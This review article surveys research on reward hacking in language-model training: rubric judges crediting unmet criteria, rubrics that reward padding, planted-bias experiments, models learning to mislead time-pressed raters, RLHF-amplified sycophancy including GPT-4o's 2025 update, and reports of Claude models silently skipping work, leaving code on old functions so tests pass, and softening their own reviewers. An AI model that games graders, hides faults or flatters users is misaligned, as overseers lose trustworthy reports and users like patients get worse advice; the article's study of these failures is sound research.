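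Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on a hard-to-measure task, writing stories. The policy writes two stories, a judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with held-out votes 79 per cent of the time. Ratings came from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. One policy, trained against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, rose to a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501.

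As in the earlier work, larger judges generally produced better policies. But with a reasoning judge of fixed size, larger policies peaked earlier. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130, the one with 4 billion at around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of the run. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

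A judge's accuracy on ready-made stories did not reliably predict how useful it was in training. One version agreed with the gold model on 79.2 per cent of human-written pairs and produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3 per cent. Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on those pairs, yet led to higher peak scores in seven of eight comparisons. This second result may be due to the gold model's similarity to those judges, since it also gives verdicts without reasoning and belongs to the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the stories, it preferred those from policies trained with no-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

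### Effort that goes where the score is

Even a judge that made no errors could make a policy's output worse if it scored only some of the qualities people value. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes this by adapting Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's economic model of employees. In the model, a policy divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. More effort improves a quality, with diminishing returns. The score covers only some of the qualities.

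Each quality has a true value to people, w, and each scored quality also has a weight in the score, r. A number λ between 0 and 1 gives the share of the policy's behaviour that the score drives. The rest follows what people want. The policy acts as if it were maximising a weighted total with these effective weights:

- Scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
- Unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

Suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally in a reply to a patient, so each has a weight of w = 1. The score covers only accuracy, with r = 1, and determines 80 per cent of behaviour. Accuracy then has an effective weight of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and clarity has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

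If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1, the policy does best by its own weights when it divides effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights, here 1 to 0.04. Accuracy then gets about 96 per cent of the effort and clarity about 4 per cent. Total quality is √0.96 + √0.04, or about 1.18. The best possible total, from an even split, is √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, so the policy's total is about 17 per cent lower.

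The loss depends heavily on how much of the behaviour the score drives:

| Behaviour driven by the score | Effort on accuracy | Effort on clarity | Shortfall in total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 96% | 4% | 17% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 26% |

Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, which is a quality's effective weight divided by its true value. Developers could estimate it before releasing a model by checking how strongly the reward model responds to each quality. Wang and Huang take an index above 1 to mean too much effort and one below 1 to mean too little, but the example shows that this can be wrong. Accuracy has an index of 1, yet it gets almost twice its ideal share of effort because the index for clarity is only 0.2, so developers should compare the indices with one another rather than with 1.

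### Whether the loss is inevitable

Wang and Huang say their result makes reward hacking a structural feature of training rather than a bug that developers can fix. They prove that total quality falls short of what the ideal division of effort would produce, but training could still make a model much better than it was.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, building on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, distinguishes cases where maximising a proxy improves on the starting point from cases where it makes things worse. In one example, a world's value is its happiness plus its beauty, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. The best possible total is about 6.6, but maximising happiness alone always ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That slightly improves a world that began with 2 of each, for a total of 4, but lowers the value of a world that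 began with 3 of each, for a total of 6. In Neth's account, maximising a proxy eventually does worse than leaving things alone if the starting point has some of an unscored quality and is better than every possible outcome in which that quality is at its minimum.

By this reasoning, optimising an incomplete score can do little harm to a pretrained model that can barely answer a question, but more to a model that already gives accurate, clear and tactful advice. Neth's condition covers only the end result of unlimited optimisation, not how soon quality starts to decline.

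The fixed budget is another strong assumption. It makes some sense for a single answer, since a model can write and compute only so much, but training can also make a model more capable. Suppose the untrained model has half the effective effort of the trained one and divides it evenly between accuracy and clarity. Its total quality is √0.25 + √0.25, or 1. Training that doubles the effort but puts 96% of it into accuracy raises the total to 1.18, even though clarity drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

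Raising an imperfect score doesn't always lower some aspect of quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the well-tuned policies beat models trained only by imitation on all four aspects that people rated: coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger policy received full marks for overall quality on 45 per cent of its summaries, against 20 per cent for the same-sized model trained by imitation. Qualities can also improve together when they depend on the same work, as when careful reasoning makes an answer more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the loss of quality.

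The proof also assumes that the score drives at least some of the behaviour. This is reasonable, since training would otherwise have no effect, but the size of the effect matters. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing what a model does with and without evaluation, but they don't report a value for any real model. If λ were 20 per cent, the loss in the example would be unavoidable but too small for most people to notice.

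Their objection to overall grades is less convincing. They argue that a single number, however sophisticated the judge, gives the policy only one dimension of feedback and so leaves nearly all aspects of quality uncontrolled. But one number can reward many qualities at once. If a grade equalled true quality, a policy that maximised it would divide its effort ideally among them. The distortion comes from giving qualities the wrong relative weights, including a weight of zero.

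Wang and Huang also argue that the distortion grows without limit as agents gain more tools. Tools can interact, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with 10 tools to 4,950 with 100. Unless spending on evaluation keeps pace, the share of qualities that the score covers shrinks towards zero. But their proof doesn't establish that the distortion must keep growing, and an extension of the worked example contradicts it. If accuracy remains the only scored quality and each unscored quality is as valuable as clarity, total quality is about 25 per cent below the best possible with five unscored qualities, but less than 7 per cent below with 100. The gap is smaller with 100 because 80 per cent of the effort then goes to the unscored qualities and is split evenly among them.

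## How models game rubric scores: judge errors and missing criteria

Rubric rewards can fail because the judge credits criteria that an answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something people care about, such as brevity. A better judge makes fewer mistakes but cannot supply a missing criterion, so the fix depends on which problem a developer has. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured the two problems separately.

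### Counting undeserved credit

The Scale AI researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, with about 26 criteria on average in a sample of 500. In each field, they trained one copy of the model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the answers, and these scores were not used in training. Because the panel and the training judge scored the same answers against the same rubrics, any difference between their scores comes from the judging.

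Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge newly credits the reply to the dizzy patient with meeting two criteria: naming warning signs (weight 4) and advising her to stand up slowly (weight 3). If all three reference judges find no warning signs in the reply, the rate is 4/7, or 57 per cent. If even one of them accepts the warning signs, the rate is zero, so the measure is a conservative estimate of undeserved credit.

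| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy: start, peak, step 450 | 21.4, 29.3, 27.7 | 21.4, 31.9, 31.6 |

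Some of the rise under the weak judge could happen even if the policy learned no new ways to exploit the judge's errors. As real improvements run out, mistakes make up a larger share of new credit, and a criterion the judge scores inconsistently can count as newly credited several times. In medicine, the panel's scores for the answers rose from 0.25 out of 1 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept climbing until the end of the run or very near it. Training against the weak judge therefore improved the answers for a while, but the later gains in reward were mostly false.

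Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern with the newer Qwen3-8B, whose score from the training judge reached 72 per cent while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent and then fell.

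The panel consists of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts, on about 3,200 marks in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, within the range that studies report for agreement between human graders. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

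The two training judges were only four to six points apart on ready-made answers, yet the weak one gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one when a policy was trained against it. The strong judge matches experts about as well as the panel does, so the panel may sometimes be wrong when it overrules that judge. The 15 to 28 per cent of new credit that the panel rejected could include many such errors. However, a constant error rate in the panel would not explain the upward trend under the weak judge.

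### What the judges get wrong

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each undeserved credit in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the 53,447 descriptions into types:

- In 36.0 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. If a criterion asks for warning signs and where to get help, the judge might accept the signs alone.
- In 34.6 per cent, the judge treated something implied or absent as if the answer had stated it. A reply that says "medication changes need care" might get credit for telling the patient not to stop suddenly.
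- In 29.4 per cent, the judge accepted a loose match. The criterion might require an explanation of how the drug lowers blood pressure, and the reply might only mention that dizziness is a common side effect.

The grading instructions already told judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so clearer instructions may not help much. The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses are common to rubric judging in general, not specific to one model. But the same two models described and sorted every case, which could make the proportions look more alike than they are.

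Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the judges more directly by editing answers. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving only the generic sentences. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic sentences and kept the required content, the two judges credited the criterion in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of cases respectively. GPT-4o-mini's rate was therefore only 11 points lower without the required content than without the generic sentences. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credits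 it.

GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in the answers, which came from policies already training against a judge, so the percentages may be lower for ordinary text. They still show why exploitation is easy. A policy has little reason to learn to make specific remarks if general ones get nearly the same credit.

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Running three frontier judges on every criterion at every check is too expensive for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then compute the probability that the policy gives those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

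gap = average per token of (ln probability without the rubric − ln probability with the rubric)

Suppose the policy gives a typical token in these answers a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap in log probability is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. If the gap were zero, the policy would write the same way with or without the rubric.

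In all four runs the gap correlated closely with the panel's score, at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, which gives a developer a reason to stop. The practical benefit was small in these runs. For the three sizes of medical policy, stopping when the gap was narrowest lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent.

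While checking the method, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it could read them. That was about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without seeing them. The untrained model could already write most of what was needed to meet the criteria, but it didn't know which points would earn credit.

The gap compares the policy with the rubric, so it doesn't measure whether meeting the rubric makes an answer better. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the final checkpoint, but in medicine that policy's answers had become worse in other ways.

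### When correct judging still rewards worse answers

To find out what the rubrics missed, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare this medical policy with the model it started from. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they saw no rubric. Both ways of judging produced a winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, or 70 per cent, the judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics and the starting model when they didn't.

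The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The starting model also won more often in the other three runs, though overall quality fell less with the strong judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

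The instructions for these judges may have tilted the result. The judges were told to rate conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. They could weigh the qualities as they liked for the overall score, but a reader who wanted thorough coverage might have been more forgiving. The correctness rating also depends on the number of errors, with 5 points for one or two and 3 points for three or four. An answer that is nearly three times as long can therefore lose marks even if it has no more errors per sentence.

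The trained answers averaged 5,778 characters, against 2,086. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more of the criteria that reward including something also contained more claims and more false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria an answer met. If one claim in 20 is wrong, an answer with 20 claims has about one wrong claim and an answer with 55 has nearly three, any of which the dizzy patient could act on.

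Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics caused this. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but the share for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which suit almost any medical answer and rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Specific factual statements, which have to be the right ones for the question, rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent, although they carried about half of all the weight.

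On HealthBench, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, perhaps because the policy's answers grew by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 per cent of their weight to correctness and avoidance. That explanation seems less likely, because the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the judges saw no rubric.

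Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their whole explanation of the cause rests on correlations. They also trained each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the size of the declines.

### Testing the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) covers both judge errors and missing criteria. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, ran most configurations three times, and included experiments that changed one part of the reward at a time. They gave the model two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each prompt's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matches physicians' marks nearly as well as physicians match one another, graded both.

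| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Standard rubric, criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same, with the length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| One criterion added: answer the question, stay in scope, suit the asker | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, credited only in complete groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

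The policy trained on the standard rubric answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely raised appropriateness, so length alone does not explain such failures. Adding a missing criterion to the rubric recovered 8 of the 28 lost points, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. But the added criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness test measures, so some recovery was likely.

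The wording of the criteria is only part of the problem, because changing how they combine helped just as much. However, none of the changes in the table restored more than about two-fifths of the loss. When points are added up, an answer can miss the most important recommendation and make up the points with easier items. The researchers checked this incentive by editing 300 answers from the untrained model. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by 1.1.

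The reversal also depends on the kind of work. Two judge models from different families compared trained and untrained answers without a rubric. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 per cent of the pairs they could decide. The figures were 24 and 45 per cent in dialogue and 0 and 1 per cent in writing, so both judges favoured the trained model in those two areas. No human readers compared the answers, and the judges may share preferences in prose that people do not have. With that reservation, rubric training seems most dangerous where one decision matters far more than the rest of the answer.

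### Planting a weakness and watching the policy find it

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows when the policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that avoids both difficulties by planting a known bias:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

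The researchers can still see the ordinary score, so they can tell when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. They tried four features (particular words, polite closings, self-praise and a fixed three-part layout) on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations.

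Wang and colleagues counted exploitation as starting once the training reward had pulled away from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. This happened anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain the variation, they looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and divided the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that a poor one did. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers.

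| Planted feature | Prompts | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part layout | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

On each set of prompts, the policy exploited features sooner when they already appeared alongside good work. Ordinary training probably reinforces such features along with the good answers that contain them, which makes them common enough for the bonus to reinforce them on its own. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. The result suggests that biases towards things good answers tend to have anyway, such as length, are more urgent to fix than bizarre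 ones.

Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part layout spread more slowly, apparently because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly for that layout, Qwen3-4B produced it 66 per cent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for the other features.

Planted biases made the trained models worse. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The damage often did not show up in scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, although its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

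Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training records for the start of exploitation. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the bonus or the planted feature. The agent compares early answers with late ones and proposes a shortcut the policy may be using. It then measures how often that shortcut appears at different steps to narrow down when it became common. The best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps when it ran on a model from the same Qwen family, and by 45 or more with Anthropic's own models. A simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation missed exploitation in three of the six runs.

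The agent was better at identifying when exploitation began than at identifying what kind it was. On HealthBench, one version mislabelled a planted preference for certain words as self-praise. Every run in the comparison had a planted bias, so the results can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. These shortcuts also leave visible signs in the text, whereas an answer that buries an emergency referral under sound but unnecessary advice has no telltale phrase to search for.

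### How the gains and the losses fit together

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics worked better than direct grades on HealthBench, even with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose team included Gunjal, are consistent with this. Their medical policies improved on HealthBench from 21.4 to 31.6 when trained with the strong judge and to 27.7 with the weak one, as graded by GPT-4.1, which had supplied none of the training rewards. The two papers differ mainly in what they measured afterwards.

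HealthBench gives 76 per cent of its weight to criteria for including something. A policy that learns to cover more points will score well, which is an improvement if its earlier answers left out things that patients needed. The score gives much less weight to whether the reader can find the important advice, or to how many false statements accompany it. Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubric training with another form of training, whereas the judges without a rubric compared the rubric-trained model with the untrained one. So rubrics can be a better reward than direct grades and still produce answers that those judges like less than the untrained model's.

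The scoring method may also explain some of the difference. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a single overall grade, which also harmed appropriateness the least among the rubric rewards compared in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Mahmoud and colleagues instead added up separate marks.

Gunjal and colleagues also reported a gain on GPQA-Diamond, but its questions are multiple-choice, so an answer loses no marks for being long or unfocused. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained its science policy on the science rubrics they had released, which allows a direct comparison. The policy's average GPQA-Diamond score rose from 41.1 to 44.7, although one of the three runs ended below the starting point. On open research questions, its answers covered more of the required material (62.9 per cent against 51.8) but became more repetitive and less suited to the person asking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro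 chose the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna chose them in only 15.

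## Learning to look successful to the evaluator

An 11,000-character answer about a baby's fever is obviously too long, but other faults in open-ended work are harder to spot. An agent can skip an experiment and still write a confident summary. If the evaluator misses the fault, the work gets the same reward as work without it, so training reinforces both, and hiding a fault is often easier than removing it.

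### When hiding a fault pays

Suppose an agent has written a report with a mistake in its analysis. The evaluator gives 0.8 to a report with no visible mistake and 0.4 to one with a visible mistake. If the agent attempts a repair that works 30 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the mistake visible, it earns an average of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.52. If it instead hides the mistake, and the evaluator catches this with probability p and then gives zero, it earns an average of 0.8 × (1 − p), which is more than 0.52 if p is below 35 per cent.

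A more capable policy that can repair the mistake 80 per cent of the time earns 0.72 from trying, so hiding the mistake earns more only if the evaluator catches it less than 10 per cent of the time. The incentive to hide is therefore strongest on work that is hard for the model to do and hard for the evaluator to check. Disclosing the mistake earns either policy 0.4, which is less than hiding it earns if the evaluator catches fewer than half of hidden mistakes.

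None of this requires an intention to deceive, because a smooth summary scores well even if it omits a failure only by chance.

### Raters with three minutes to decide

People miss faults when they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models to exploit this. They used small models, with 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct results, so the researchers could check the raters' verdicts against them.

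For the questions, one policy trained against a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another trained against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, the policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

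Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, and the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Rise in the share of outputs that raters approved | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
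|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same problems. The raters tried as hard as before, taking the full three minutes on the questions and slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the raters' own tests. A policy that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness misled people far less, which suggests the flawed reward was responsible.

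The reward in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was more flawed than the paper disclosed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimated that the remaining text was too short to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not distinguish a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one.

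When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original run it had gone from about 52 to about 50. They had also switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. When they kept those two changes but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the policy learned so little, but perhaps not all of the original result. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also have limited information.

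The experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training misleads raters. It is better evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward has access to the truth, because the human raters did have the passage and still accepted more wrong answers. Leaving out the passage is a mistake in a reading test, but a similar omission is normal when a judge scores a literature review without reading the papers it cites.

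### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also reward a fault because they like it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user can become a strong tendency in the trained policy.

Suppose the dizzy patient writes that she is sure she can stop her drug at once, and she is wrong. The starting model agrees with her 30 per cent of the time. If 52.5 per cent of raters prefer a reply that agrees, the Bradley-Terry formula puts that reply ahead by ln(0.525/0.475), or 0.1. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.1/β):

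| β | Share of replies that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.05 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 98% |

If 52.5 per cent of raters had preferred the correction, a β of 0.1 would have cut agreement to 14 per cent. The starting model matters too. One that agreed with her in 1 per cent of replies would agree in only about 3 per cent after training with the same β.

The reward model has to fit many different pairs of replies at once. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when preferences fit the formula, the reward favours agreement if the average of ln(p/(1 − p)) across pairs is positive and correction if it is negative, where p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply. Suppose 55 per cent prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, and 95 per cent prefer the correction in the tenth. The average is −0.11, so the reward favours correction. Strong objections to one dangerous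 reply can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for pleasant ones. But heavy optimisation can reverse this result, because a few agreeing replies with very high scores may come to dominate.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Because the model had been told to agree or correct, the researchers also tried best-of-n sampling on ordinary replies from another model. As the number of samples grew, the highest-scoring reply agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others.

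The smallest correction that stops the drift is a penalty on replies that agree with a mistaken user. In the patient's case, a penalty of 0.1 would hold agreement at 30 per cent. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the rater wrote the prompt, since the rater may then share the mistake. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's users were rating replies to their own prompts when OpenAI released a notoriously sycophantic update in April 2025.

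OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and started to withdraw it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

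Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's benchmarks, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this decision wrong. Because user approval had probably helped to cause the sycophancy, it was unlikely to expose the problem.

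OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. A patient may give a reassuring reply a thumbs-up today and regret following its advice next week, but the rating records only the first reaction.

### Long tasks with few checks

An agent can work for hours, while its evaluator may see only the finished product and the agent's own summary. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, described what he saw while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on large, difficult projects that a program could not easily check.

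The models often stopped early and described the work as complete. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and try some extensions, it skipped substantial parts without saying so. When he asked it to restructure a program, it added new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed. The models tended to leave out difficult parts whose absence was hard to notice. But when he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said immediately that it had not.

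A second copy of the model, acting as reviewer, caught some of these problems. But reviewers often believed flattering write-ups, and they were much more likely to miss cheating when Greenblatt did not tell them what kind to look for. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. The reviewers' ratings could also poorly reflect real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

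Choosing among several attempts can make this worse. Suppose a model cheats in one run in ten without the reviewer noticing, and those runs always look better than honest ones. Picking the best-looking of ten runs, rather than one at random, raises the chance of getting a cheat from 10 per cent to 65 per cent. Greenblatt thought he saw more cheating when he used methods of this kind, although he also used them on larger tasks.

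He estimates that he solved about 80 per cent of one aspect of the problem and 50 per cent of another by using instructions, checklists and reviewers tailored to it. He also noticed that the models seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, which he thinks has partly separate causes.

He suspects the overselling arose because Anthropic's training graded hard-to-check tasks poorly, so that models scored higher when they skipped parts where a failure would be obvious and didn't mention skipping them. He was writing from outside the company and called this a guess. Other pressures could produce some of the same behaviour. For example, Opus 4.5 often finished just before it reached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, which might reflect a penalty in training for exceeding that limit.

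Research on other models gives this explanation some support. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on OpenAI's o3. The researchers taught o3 what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then tested it on cases where these conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. Rogero also cites an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat in training began to misbehave in other ways. Training on human feedback removed this misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, as one would expect if raters can remove only what they see.

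Greenblatt put the chance that these problems would be greatly reduced in the year to April 2027 at about 70 per cent, and the chance that they would virtually disappear at about 45 per cent. Both forecasts assume tasks that are as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about what good work is.

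### Replies to Greenblatt

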